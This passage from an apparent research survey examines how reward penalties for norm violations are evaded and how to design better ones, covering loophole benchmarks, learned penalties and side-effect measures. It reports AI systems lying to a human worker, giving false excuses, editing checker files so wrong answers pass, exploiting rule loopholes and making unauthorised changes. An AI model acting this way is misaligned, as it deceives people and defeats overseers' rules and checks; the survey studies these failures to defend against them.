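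A designer who wants to prevent every change can base the violation condition on the outcome. The agent would then lose reward whenever a customer with a basic economy ticket ended up on a different flight, whatever steps led there.

### Acting through another agent

A penalty that applies only to the agent's own actions does not cover what the agent gets others to do. In early experiments with *StarCraft II*, agents learned to move their units outside the area where the training program controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle for them. Rewards rose, and the researchers thought training was going well until they watched the battles. They fixed the problem by changing what happened at the boundary.

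An agent can also use a person in place of the computer player. In a safety test, the language model GPT-4 used the website TaskRabbit to get a worker to solve a puzzle designed to block computer programs. When the worker asked whether GPT-4 was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. Dharna and colleagues point out that the testers had suggested hiring a worker and passed on the model's messages, but the model came up with the lie itself.

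The designer could close this loophole by penalising the outcome no matter who causes it, but would then have to decide how much influence makes an agent responsible.

### Telling loopholes from other failures

Comparing the two costs separates loopholes from open violations and from false alarms:

| | Low intended cost | High intended cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low written cost** | Compliance: the robot waits aside | Loophole: the robot shuffles |
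| **High written cost** | False alarm: the robot loses 50 for a harmless crossing | Open violation: the robot stands in the doorway |

In an open violation, the agent accepts the penalty because breaking the norm earns more reward than the penalty takes away, as the milk robot did when its penalty weight was too low. These violations appear in the designer's records, and a larger penalty could stop them. A larger penalty has no effect on a loophole that the penalty doesn't cover, and it makes false alarms more harmful.

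Sometimes nobody has written a penalty for the harmful behavior. Researchers trained a controller to hold hot plasma steady inside a fusion reactor. It succeeded by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose. This strained the machine so much that the reactor's operators asked the researchers never to use that method again. Human engineers would have known to avoid it, but the controller had no information about the strain. The researchers removed those coils from its control, and it learned to hold the plasma steady without them.

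An honest misunderstanding is also different, because the agent has the wrong idea of what the norm requires, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in NormGym. A robot trained only on rewards and penalties has no idea of the norm's purpose, so it can't misunderstand it. The robot shuffles because shuffling earns the most reward, and the designer has to change the condition to stop it.

Language models are harder to classify because they read rules as well as learn from rewards. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) separates reward hacking, which a model learns during training, from exploiting flaws in a task description after training. The airline case is the second kind. When Anthropic reworded the policy to say it was meant to prevent any path to a change, the model stopped using the loopholes. The model may have misunderstood the airline's purpose before the rewording,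 but the new wording also made the rule broader, so the model may just have followed the letter of a stricter rule.

Even the designers' purpose can be unclear. Meta trained Cicero, an agent that plays the negotiation game *Diplomacy*, to send messages that matched its plans. When it planned to betray an ally, a filter blocked honest messages that would have harmed its position, so Cicero often sent nothing. Afterwards it sometimes apologised and falsely said that it had not seen the ally's message in time. Neither the silence nor the excuse misstated its plans. If the rule was meant to make Cicero honest, both were loopholes. But Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, says the reason for the rule was strategic, because players lose others' trust by lying. On that view, the silence served the rule's purpose, and so did the excuse as long as the ally believed it. Designers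 should therefore write down a norm's purpose along with its violation condition, so that others can judge what the agent was meant to give up by complying.

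## Whether higher penalties and added rules stop loophole-seeking

A designer who discovers a loophole can raise the penalty or add a rule against the new behaviour. A higher penalty does not discourage behaviour that the violation condition misses, such as shuffling in a doorway. An added rule covers that behaviour, but the agent may find another loophole. Liu, Mou and colleagues tested both remedies on language models in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026).

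### Loopholes in simulated regulations

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, SocioHack, has 72 simulated rule systems. They rebuilt 32 from real regulations, on subjects such as insider trading and airline tickets, and left out the amendments that later closed known loopholes. They built another 20 around planted loopholes, then rewrote those to make 20 more set in invented worlds.

In each training round, a 30-billion-parameter language model reads the rules, its role and a list of outcomes that gain or lose points. Without being asked to look for loopholes, it writes six plans in ordinary language. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions from a hidden list, works out their results from a fixed description of the system, and adds up the points. A plan that breaks a current rule earns nothing. When a plan succeeds through a loophole, Gemini writes a rule to close it, and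 the trained model sees the longer list in the next round.

Over ten rounds, the model's strategies exploited 61.25 per cent of the gaps that the historical amendments had closed (the recall), and 90.85 per cent of its strategies matched an amendment (the precision). Four other models trained in the same way had recalls between 46 and 52 per cent.

### Raising the penalties

Liu and colleagues multiplied every loss of points in the historical systems by a factor between 0 and 20. Higher factors delayed the first successful loophole, but recall changed little, and the model still found most of the loopholes at a factor of 20.

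One reason is that the penalties were tied to specific outcomes. In a social-media system, for example, the actor loses 10 points if the platform removes its content and 100 if the platform suspends its account. A plan that avoids these outcomes keeps its full score however much the penalties are multiplied, even if it defeats the purpose of the rules.

The way the training program calculates rewards also weakens the test. A plan that breaks no rule earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the round's valid plans. Suppose one plan gains 100 points and loses 10 before the penalty factor is applied, and another gains 60 and loses nothing. The second plan ranks higher once the factor exceeds 4, so raising it from 5 to 20 doesn't change their order. With an ordinary norm penalty, the first plan's reward would keep falling as the factor rose.

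Recall is also a poor measure of how often an agent exploits loopholes. An amendment counts as rediscovered if even one strategy matches it, so a penalty could make exploits much rarer without lowering recall. The experiment shows that higher penalties did not stop the model from discovering loopholes, but it does not establish how much they would reduce exploitation by a fully trained agent.

Liu and colleagues also tried defences that restrain the training itself, in three systems covering insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy. Without any defence, average recall was 0.70. The strongest defence reduced it to 0.57 by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the model's plans are, from 1.0 to 0.3. That drop may be partly noise, since recall in the insider-trading system was 0.30 at a temperature of 0.3, 0.60 at 0.5 and 0.30 again at 0.7. The model also needs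 variety to discover good lawful plans. Pulling the model towards its original behaviour or periodically resetting its trained weights made little difference.

### Adding rules for a hundred rounds

In five of the historical systems, Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds. The model found 219 loopholes in total, and the lists grew by 198 rules. Scores peaked early in most runs, but new loopholes kept appearing. In the patent and credit-card systems, the model's later plans used the wording of the new rules but kept the old mechanism. Liu and colleagues explain that many of the rules prohibited the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism.

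The added rules had some effect. In four of the five runs, none of the plans in the last round passed, and in the fifth only one in six did. The rules may have finally closed the loopholes, or they may have become so restrictive that lawful plans failed too. A designer needs to know which, because rules that block every plan leave the agent unable to act.

### How much SocioHack can establish

Language models wrote the plans, simulated their results and judged whether each plan matched an amendment. To check the judge, two people independently labelled 100 pairs of strategies and amendments. They agreed on 83, and a third person settled the rest. The judge agreed with the final labels on 93. In three of its seven errors, it credited the model with finding a loophole when the model had done what the amendment required.

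The simulator's readings were less reliable when a plan triggered any of the listed actions. Both human checkers accepted its reading for only 74 per cent of 46 such plans. Liu and colleagues also asked the model being trained to predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher, and it was right 53.7 per cent of the time. They take this as evidence that the model was exploiting the rules and not the simulator's preferences. The evidence is weak, because a model can learn to write plans that a simulator favours without learning to predict its scores.

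Counting matches with known amendments also favors plans that cover many techniques. One airline plan matched nine of the ten amendments because it combined many techniques, each described briefly. The count misses loopholes that no regulator has noticed, so a strategy that matches no amendment may be a new loophole or a lawful plan.

The next table shows the recall of training and of three simpler searches that used the same number of plans without changing the model's weights.

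| Search | Historical | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large batch of plans | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompts with the growing list of rules | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Much of the ability to find loopholes was therefore present before training. Training added 7.5 percentage points over the best simple search on the historical systems and nothing on the other two sets. The model may have read about the real amendments, which are public. However, models trained only on the historical systems did better on the other two sets than models trained directly on those sets, by more than 15 points at their best. This suggests that they learned something more general than a list of known cases.

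### Where penalties and repairs have worked

A larger penalty can reduce cheating when the detector catches every way to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models arithmetic puzzles and the program that checked the answers. A model could solve the puzzle or edit the files so that a wrong answer passed. Every cheat required an edit, so a simple comparison of the files would detect it.

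The most susceptible model ended up cheating in 96 per cent of its answers. Khalifa and colleagues then subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 whenever it cheated. All three penalties brought cheating below 20 per cent. Larger penalties worked better, and the model kept improving at the puzzles. With the largest penalty, a cheat still earned 0.25, so an honest attempt had a higher expected reward only when the model had more than a 25 per cent chance of solving the puzzle. Adding a strict prohibition to the prompt stopped the cheating, but the model then solved no puzzles.

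Repeated repairs to a reward can help even if they never end. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used scoring rules written by one model to train others to write medical answers. Before training on a task, one copy of a model wrote the most useless answer it could that still scored well, and another copy wrote an honest answer without seeing the rules. A new scoring rule was kept only if it favoured the honest answer over the useless one.

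After the first repair during training, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. But the repairs made while preparing the tasks reduced the average lead of a new exploit over the honest answer from 0.43 to 0.01. That average overstates the repairs' effect, because the program adopted a repair only if it reduced the lead. The trained model also benefited, and its score on a test written by physicians rose from 0.506 to 0.533 when Dai and colleagues added the adversary.

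The designer of a norm penalty can use the same check by testing each proposed rule on two recorded runs, one that exploits a loophole and one that is lawful. The rule should penalise only the run that exploits the loophole.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes how developers used an agent to look for exploits in the environments for training coding agents. They closed the exploits it found and repeated the search until it found no more. The agent uncovered many that the developers had not seen during training. This process is easier in software, where designers can block access to a file, than in a regulation that people can satisfy in countless ways. A stronger agent might also find exploits that this one missed.

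*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues against patching behaviours one at a time, and favours more detailed and checkable rewards, limits on how far training can change a model, and evaluators that change along with the model. Dai and colleagues' method takes the last of these approaches. Their work also suggests looking for wrong or unsafe statements that no scoring rule penalises, which appeared in a third of the 12,147 exploits they classified.

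### Penalising the harm itself

A penalty for a harmful outcome applies however the agent causes it, including in ways nobody has thought of. *The Helpful Agent Problem* gives an example in which rules about permissions would not have been enough. Agents changed files for one another without the required review, although each had permission to edit the files it changed. In tasks designed so that a careless change would cause damage, 43.7 per cent of these favours harmed another team, even though a safe way to help always existed. A penalty for breaking another team's software would apply to all of these harmful favours.

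Such a penalty requires measuring the harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that this is possible in simulated office software, where a program can compare every change with what the user authorised. Across 201 tasks and 11 models, agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. A penalty for missing the goal would not have applied to those successful runs.

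The harm from defeating a regulation is harder to measure. It may appear years later, affect people who have no contact with the agent, or result from many actors doing the same thing. Discounting weakens a penalty that arrives late, and an agent penalised for harm that others partly caused may lose reward for things it could not prevent. The agent may also learn to hide the harm from whatever measures it. Penalising outcomes therefore works best for harm that appears quickly in records the agent cannot alter. For slower harm, the designer still needs rules about conduct.

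### Treating the written penalty as evidence

Another approach is to have the agent doubt the reward it has been given. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, introduced, the agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that led to good behaviour in the settings the designer had in mind:

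P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in those settings)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and β represents how good the agent assumes the designer is at writing rewards. The agent uses this formula to work out how likely each possible true reward is, and then plans cautiously.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and can take 10 steps across lava or 14 steps around it. The designer tested the reward only on grass and dirt and never mentioned lava. Taken literally, the reward favours the short route, which scores −10 against −14 for the long one. But a true reward that subtracts 50 for lava would have produced the same behaviour in the tests, so the tests don't rule it out. If the robot plans for the worst case, it scores the short route at −60 and the long one at −14, and goes around.

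Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small simulated landscapes. Robots that used it entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no sensor designed to recognise lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when a program first classified the terrain as grass, dirt or target. The literal robots did worse because the program could mistake lava for the target. The other robots did worse because the classification made it harder to infer which rewards were plausible.

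A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, so it will miss a pot of gold as well as lava. The method works only if the rewards the agent considers include the true one, or something close to it, and the 2017 version handles only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. It also protects better against problems in new situations than against loopholes that were already present in the designer's tests. If a robot could already shuffle in the doorway during those tests, the method would treat shuffling as behaviour that the designer wanted.

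*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also allows for the possibility that the written reward is wrong. It describes training an agent against a set of plausible rewards, all of which correlate sufficiently with the true one. The designer still has to decide how closely the rewards must correlate. A wide set may make the agent overcautious, while a narrow one may exclude the true reward.

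### Penalising side effects in general

A designer who cannot list every kind of harm can penalise large changes to the world. The penalty needs a baseline state to compare with the present one, and a measure of the difference. The starting state is a poor baseline because agents then lose reward for changes they did not cause, as they did in SafeLife. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) instead uses the state that would follow if the agent did nothing on the current step. The agent then loses no reward for doing nothing, and does not lose reward repeatedly for one action.

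*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures the difference by how many states the agent can still reach, compared with the baseline. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, while moving the vase does not. Attainable utility preservation, the method that Turner and colleagues used in SafeLife, compares how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. In the version that Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set out, the reward is

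R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

where Qᵢ is the best return the agent could get from goal i after the action. Suppose the other goals are watering plants and polishing a vase, each worth 10 if the robot does nothing now. Breaking the vase reduces the second to 0, so the fraction is 10/20 and the robot loses half of λ.

These penalties cover some harms that nobody listed, but they miss harm that leaves the agent's options unchanged. For example, a robot that blocks a doorway for four steps can still do everything afterwards that it could do before. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) similarly objects that such methods protect the agent's own future options and not those of the people it affects. Either method would do little to enforce a norm against deceiving customers, because a successful lie may not reduce what the agent can do next.

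Overman and Bayati point out that attainable utility preservation also requires the agent to compute the best return for every extra goal, gives no principled way to choose λ, and guarantees no limit on violations. Their alternative replaces the extra goals with scores from several smaller language models, each of which looks for one kind of wrongdoing. It penalises an action according to how far its scores differ from those of a safe action. As in the Lagrangian method, λ adjusts to the rate of violations, but it does so after every step and counts only avoidable violations. They tested this on a text adventure game, with ten runs of 100 steps per setting:

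| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

The agent could roughly halve its violations with little loss of reward, but reducing them further meant losing more reward. A language model decided what counted as a violation, so any loophole it missed would have counted as compliance and would not have raised λ.

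### Reviewing new strategies

People can recognise a loophole that no rule describes if they see it. Liu and colleagues recommend review by independent adversaries and experts, but did not test such review. They had the trained model review its own strategies, and it flagged only 37 per cent of the loopholes as exploitative. The model did better when a strategy openly mentioned law or ethics, and often missed loopholes that depended on unclear procedures.

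*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes people's experience with AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for mathematical results by rewriting programs. One user found that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant. Users said such exploits were hard to foresee and took a lot of work to close. An automated critic caught many common problems before the search began, but new exploits often emerged during the search, so reviewers had to keep checking the results.

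Reviewers may need to correct only part of the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method in which reviewers compare the trained agent's runs with those of a trusted reference policy. The method then changes the reward only for steps that the original reward wrongly rated highly. On benchmark tasks known for reward hacking, this worked substantially better than learning a whole reward from people's preferences. The reference runs also make the reviewers' job easier by showing what an acceptable solution looks like.

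Reviewers will still disagree. The two people who checked SocioHack's judge disagreed on 17 of 100 pairs, even though they had the amendment. Someone reviewing a new strategy has no amendment and can consult only the norm's purpose, if the designer has written it down.

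## Learning the penalty from examples, sanctions or judgements

US law defines spoofing by the trader's intention to cancel an order before anyone accepts it, as Byrd explains. A program that sees only the orders cannot check an intention, although it can learn from examples of the offence. In such cases, a designer can use a learned penalty, whose violation condition is a model trained on examples, sanctions or judgements. In its simplest form, the new reward is

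r′ = r − λ c(s, a)

where c(s, a) is the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that taking action a in state s breaks the norm. With a hand-written condition, c is always exactly 0 or 1. Many published methods combine the model's output with the reward in some other way, which affects what they can deter.

### Stories

The children's comic strip *Goofus & Gallant* comes with good and bad conduct already labelled, because Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. In 2019, Frazier and colleagues used the strip to train a classifier that reads a sentence and produces two scores, L₊ for normative conduct and L₋ for its opposite. It correctly classified up to 90 per cent of descriptions from the comic, and about 83 and 85 per cent of those from two other collections.

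Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used this classifier to guide agents through three text games. The agents chose from lists of commands, and online workers wrote fuller descriptions of each command for the classifier to read. Al Nahian and colleagues tried three ways of using the scores:

- Multiply the task reward by L₊.
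- Multiply the task reward by L₊ − L₋, which turns a gain into a loss when L₋ is the larger score.
- Leave the reward alone, and multiply the agent's own score for each available action by L₊ − L₋ before it chooses.

In one game, a superhero can stop a bank robbery through violence or by a longer, peaceful route. An agent trained on the task reward alone favoured violence. Agents trained with either of the multiplied rewards almost always took the peaceful route, and re-ranking the actions led to it more than half the time.

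In another game, a post-office clerk earns reward for stamping forms and loses the reward for one form each time it helps somebody. The agents with multiplied rewards hardly ever helped. The agent with re-ranked actions helped far more often but earned only about 40 per cent of the highest task score.

Multiplying the task reward by the score probably failed here because helping earns no task reward, so the product is zero whatever the score. For the same reason, multiplication cannot penalise a harmful act that earns nothing at the time, such as pushing past a customer on the way to a form, whereas a subtracted penalty can.

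The classifier's scores for the games were also doubtful. The table shows its average confidence for six of the commands.

| Command | Normative | Non-normative |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the informant | 0.333 | 0.294 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Persuade the robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Walk south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

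On these averages, asking the informant scores better than beating the informant, but shooting the robbers scores slightly better than persuading them to surrender. If a designer subtracted λ times the amount by which the second score exceeds the first, walking south would incur a penalty of 0.086λ, more than three times the penalty for beating the informant, and annoying teammates would incur none. The wording of the descriptions also mattered. With one of the three sets, the classifier misjudged some commands and the superhero mixed violent and peaceful actions.

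### Demonstrations

A designer can also infer a norm from what well-behaved people do. Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. In this method, one neural network learns to tell the demonstrators' actions from the agent's, while the agent learns to act more like the demonstrators. The first network contains a function f(s, a), which serves as the learned reward for following the norm. On each step, the agent receives

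w [f(s, a) − log π(a|s)] + (1 − w) r(s, a)

Here π(a|s) is the agent's probability of choosing that action, and the logarithm encourages varied behaviour. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the norm counts compared with the task.

Peschl's test used a simulated burning warehouse. The robot earned the task reward for spending time on one square, for example to fight the fire. Lost workers could escape only if the robot reached them within 100 steps. In ten human demonstrations, the robot headed for the workers and ignored the fire. With w = 0.1, the trained robot rescued workers and also spent time on the fire. The demonstrators did not have to be good at the task, because the robot learned it from the task reward.

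Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, replaced the hand-picked weight with one learned from choices between pairs of the agent's runs. They assume that the chance of preferring run i to run j is

exp(w · r(i)) / [exp(w · r(i)) + exp(w · r(j))]

where r(i) lists run i's totals for the task and for each learned norm, and w lists their weights. Each answer raises the probability of the weights that predicted it, and the agent then trains with the average weights. The program picks pairs of runs whose comparison should rule out as many weights as possible.

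In a version of the rescue task with six people and 75 steps, Peschl and colleagues compared this method with one that learns a whole reward from preferences:

| Method | Comparisons | People saved | Steps spent on the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm from demonstrations, weights from preferences | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 |
| Whole reward from preferences | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 |

The first method also had the task reward and 50 demonstrations, which the second could not use. A program produced the demonstrations and answered the questions, so the experiment does not show how well the method works when people's demonstrations or answers are inconsistent. In a larger delivery task, replacing one answer in ten with a random one made the agent's behaviour match the intended priorities much less closely.

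Norms on which the demonstrators agree are harder to override. In the delivery task, one demonstrator helped people and another cleaned, but both avoided breaking vases. Peschl and colleagues then trained an agent on the two learned rewards alone and, when comparing its runs, always preferred the one that broke more vases. The agent still learned to break fewer, because no combination of the two rewards with positive weights favoured breaking them. When they added the reward for deliveries, which does not depend on vases, giving it more weight led to more breakages.

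### Telling a forbidden state from an unrewarding one

Demonstrators avoid some places because a norm forbids going there and others because they have no reason to go. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning distinguishes these cases by estimating where the demonstrators would have gone if only the task reward mattered. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people choose a route with probability proportional to exp(its task reward), so they choose better routes more often but not always.

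Suppose couriers lose 1 point per step and can take an arcade (10 steps), a street (11) or a canal path (15). Ten couriers all take the street. For each route, the table gives how often couriers should take it if nothing is forbidden, and how much more probable the ten observed trips become if a norm forbids it.

| Route | Expected share of trips | Effect of forbidding it on the probability of the ten trips |
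|---|---|---|
| Arcade | 72.7% | Multiplies it by about 440,000 |
| Street | 26.8% | Makes the trips impossible |
| Canal path | 0.5% | Multiplies it by 1.05 |

The couriers' absence from the arcade is strong evidence of a norm, while their absence from the canal path is almost no evidence. In general, if a share p of expected trips would pass through a state and none of N demonstrations does, assuming the state is forbidden makes the demonstrations 1/(1 − p)ᴺ times as probable.

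This number is never below 1, so a method that only maximised probability would forbid everything the demonstrators did not do. Scobee and Sastry therefore add prohibitions one at a time, starting with the most informative, and stop when another would improve the fit too little. In a simulated grid, their method missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly any sensible route to the goal would include such a move. The omission is harmless for an agent with the same task, but an agent with a different goal might need to know about the ban.

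They also tested the method on other researchers' data from 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. The method learned a reward from walks across the empty floor, then inferred from the walks around the obstacle that something blocked the middle. It also wrongly marked three squares as forbidden.

The inference depends on an accurate task reward. If the arcade has a slippery floor that slows couriers down and the reward leaves this out, the method will infer a prohibition where there is only an inconvenience. It also cannot separate norms from physical limits. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of the law and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. Both limits look the same in the data, but only the speed limit is a norm. Finally, the method cannot infer the prohibition if even one courier breaks it.

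### Turning inferred prohibitions into a penalty

Scobee and Sastry's method needs a list of states and the probability of each transition. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of prohibitions with a neural network ζ(s, a), whose output is near 1 for permitted actions and near 0 for forbidden ones. The agent maximises

expected task reward − λ × (expected cost − α)

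where the cost comes from 1 − ζ, α is a very small allowance, and λ adjusts during training as in the Lagrangian method. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The agent learns the best policy it can under the current network.
2. The network compares the agent's runs with the experts'. It lowers ζ for what the agent does and the experts do not, and raises it for what the experts do.

The changes cancel out once the agent behaves like the experts. An extra term pulls ζ towards 1 to keep the number of prohibitions small.

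In one test, an agent earned 3 points each time it drove onto a golden tile on a track. Without constraints, it moved back and forth over one tile instead of driving laps. After learning from an expert that drove laps, the agent drove laps too.

In another test, a simulated four-legged robot could move more easily backwards than forwards, but the expert did not go far backwards. Anwar and colleagues compared their method with a classifier trained to tell the expert's runs from those of an unconstrained agent, and with an adapted standard imitation method. Their method and the imitation method both matched the expert, while the classifier did much worse.

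They then used each learned constraint to train two new robots, one with a different body and task and one with two disabled legs. Only the robots trained with the constraint from their own method reached expert performance. With the other two constraints, the robots committed no violations but earned less reward than robots that ignored the norm, probably because the constraints forbade too much. Counting violations alone would not have distinguished the three constraints.

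*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers versions of the method for unpredictable environments, few demonstrations and several agents. More recent work tries to get more information from the demonstrations. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the same alternating procedure and a version that infers one constraint from several tasks. Using several tasks should help with places like the canal path, since a courier whose destination lies along the canal would have a reason to use the path.

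*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses the start and goal of each new demonstration to reduce uncertainty about the constraints. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) applies a learned collision-avoidance constraint to a quadcopter and a swimming robot.

### Treating everything unseen as forbidden

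Scheutz and Little take a more cautious approach in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent treats an action as obligatory in a state if every demonstrator there took it, and as permitted if different demonstrators took different actions. It treats every action it has not seen as forbidden. In the courier example, it would avoid the canal path as strictly as the arcade.

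They tested it in a simulated supermarket where a shopper had to fetch a basket. From 1,000 demonstrations, the agent learned a single obligatory action for each of 278 of the 349 squares where it had to decide what to do. It completed the task almost every time from the start of training and broke no norms. An ordinary agent, which lost 50 points per violation, needed about 1,500 episodes to perform well.

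The comparison favours the constrained agent, because its demonstrator was an agent that had trained for 2,500 episodes with the hand-written penalty. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may just be the most efficient one. Their agent uses these rules as a filter, so no penalty enters its reward. It would have no guidance if chance took it to a square that no demonstrator had visited.

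### Public sanctions

People also reveal norms by objecting when others break them. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of drivers who honk at bad driving. Self-driving cars could learn each city's customs from a shared database of these events.

In their simulations, agents punish one another with a beam. The training data cover every occasion when one agent could have punished another, and include what that agent saw and whether it fired. Each agent uses these data to train a classifier that predicts, from what an agent sees, whether the group would disapprove. The agents also have a built-in motive to punish what the group punishes.

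The classifier therefore changes how an agent treats others, while the penalty for its own violations comes from the beams that hit it. A designer with only one agent could instead apply the classifier to that agent's own conduct:

r′ = r − λ × P(others disapprove of the conduct)

Vinitsky and colleagues tested their agents in two games in which each agent gains by leaving shared work to the others. Agents changed colour according to their recent behaviour, so that others could recognise offenders afterwards. Groups with the classifier free-rode less and earned more per agent. But the norms they adopted came from chance patterns early in training, and another norm would sometimes have been better for them.

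Sanctions measure wrongdoing only indirectly, because Vinitsky and colleagues count every missed opportunity to punish as approval. If drivers honk at 20 per cent of cars that cut in and 1 per cent of cars that drive properly, a perfectly trained classifier would output 0.2 for cutting in and 0.01 for driving properly. Cutting in would then lose only 0.19λ more than driving properly, so λ would have to exceed about 53 to deter a manoeuvre that gains 10 points. The classifier would also give low scores to serious offences that few people notice or dare to punish.

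### Inferring explicit rules

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, infer norms from whether others appear to act against their own interests. Their agent starts with a set of possible rules and a probability for each. A rule may be a prohibition or an obligation with a deadline, such as that cleaners must clean the river within 20 steps of finding it more than 30 per cent polluted. After each action it observes, the agent updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

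new probability of the rules ∝ old probability × chance of the action if everyone knew and followed those rules

For example, suppose an agent starts with a 5 per cent probability that a rule forbids taking apples from another's territory. A passer-by would take an apple 80 per cent of the time without the rule and 1 per cent of the time with it. After the agent sees one passer-by leave the apples alone, the probability of the rule rises to 21 per cent. It rises to 56 per cent after two and 86 per cent after three. If a fourth takes an apple, the probability falls to 7 per cent. It never reaches zero, so this method, unlike Scobee and Sastry's, can recover from an observed violation.

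The penalty is the expected cost of breaking the rules:

r′ = r − Σ P(rule) × C(rule)

where the sum runs over the rules that the action would break, and C is the penalty weight of each. If C is 10, taking an apple would lose 8.6 points after the third observation and 0.7 after the fourth. Calculating this for every combination of rules is too slow, so in practice the agent obeys either the rules whose probability exceeds a threshold or a random sample drawn according to the probabilities.

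Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this in a simulated world with apple trees, a river that needed cleaning and marked territories. Experienced agents began with strong beliefs in a set of norms, while newcomers began with weak beliefs. The newcomers learned the norms with orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn from sanctions by trial and error. However, they had considerable help, since they could see everything the others did and predict the effects of actions, and they knew what form a rule could take. Another advantage of explicit rules is that people can read and correct them.

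### Trained detectors

If a designer can produce labelled examples of an offence, a detector can learn to recognise it directly. Byrd produced them by adding a spoofer to a simulated stock market. This gave 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions each, of which 3.2 per cent came from the spoofer. A neural network learned to identify the spoofer's sequences using only whether each action placed or cancelled an order, and whether the order was to buy or sell. On the fifth of the data kept for testing, it missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms.

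Byrd then trained traders by Q-learning and used the detector's output, Θ, in two ways. The first method multiplied the reward for a profitable trade by 1 − Θ. The second left the reward unchanged but multiplied the estimated value of each possible action by 1 − Θ before the trader chose one. For each action, Θ was calculated as if the trader had already taken it.

| Trader | Average detector output | Average daily profit |
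|---|---|---|
| Unable to cancel orders | 0.000 | $405 |
| No guidance | 0.755 | $61,764 |
| Multiplied reward | 0.072 | $19,987 |
| Re-ranked actions | 0.043 | $21,871 |

The unguided trader learned to spoof without being told to, because spoofing was profitable. Both kinds of guidance removed most of what the detector recognised as spoofing, but cut profit to about a third.

The guided traders still earned around 50 times as much as the trader that could not spoof. They had more actions to choose from, so they may have found an honest strategy. But the high-frequency traders that spoofing harms lost about $85,000, compared with about $1,800 when the trader could not cancel orders, so the guided traders may have found a form of manipulation unlike the examples. Byrd defines spoofing in these experiments as whatever the detector flags, so the results cannot show which explanation is right.

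Multiplying the reward also limits deterrence, because it can cancel the profit from spoofing but never turn it into a loss. If the first two strategies in the table were the only options, Θ would have to exceed 0.993 before spoofing became less profitable than the $405 strategy. With a subtracted penalty, the designer could compensate for a less confident detector by raising the penalty weight.

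### Language models as judges

A language model can judge conduct against a norm written in ordinary language, so the designer may not need labelled examples for training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down the norm, its purpose and its exceptions.
2. Give the model this text and a record of what the agent did, and ask for the probability that the agent broke the norm.
3. Compare the model's answers with people's judgements on a sample of cases, including cases near the borderline.
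4. Subtract λ times the probability from the agent's reward.

A designer can also train the judge, as in Safe RLHF. A prompted judge is easier to change, since the designer can add an exception by editing a sentence in its prompt. It can also take the norm's purpose into account, so it might penalize a robot for shuffling in a doorway even though the rule mentions only standing still.

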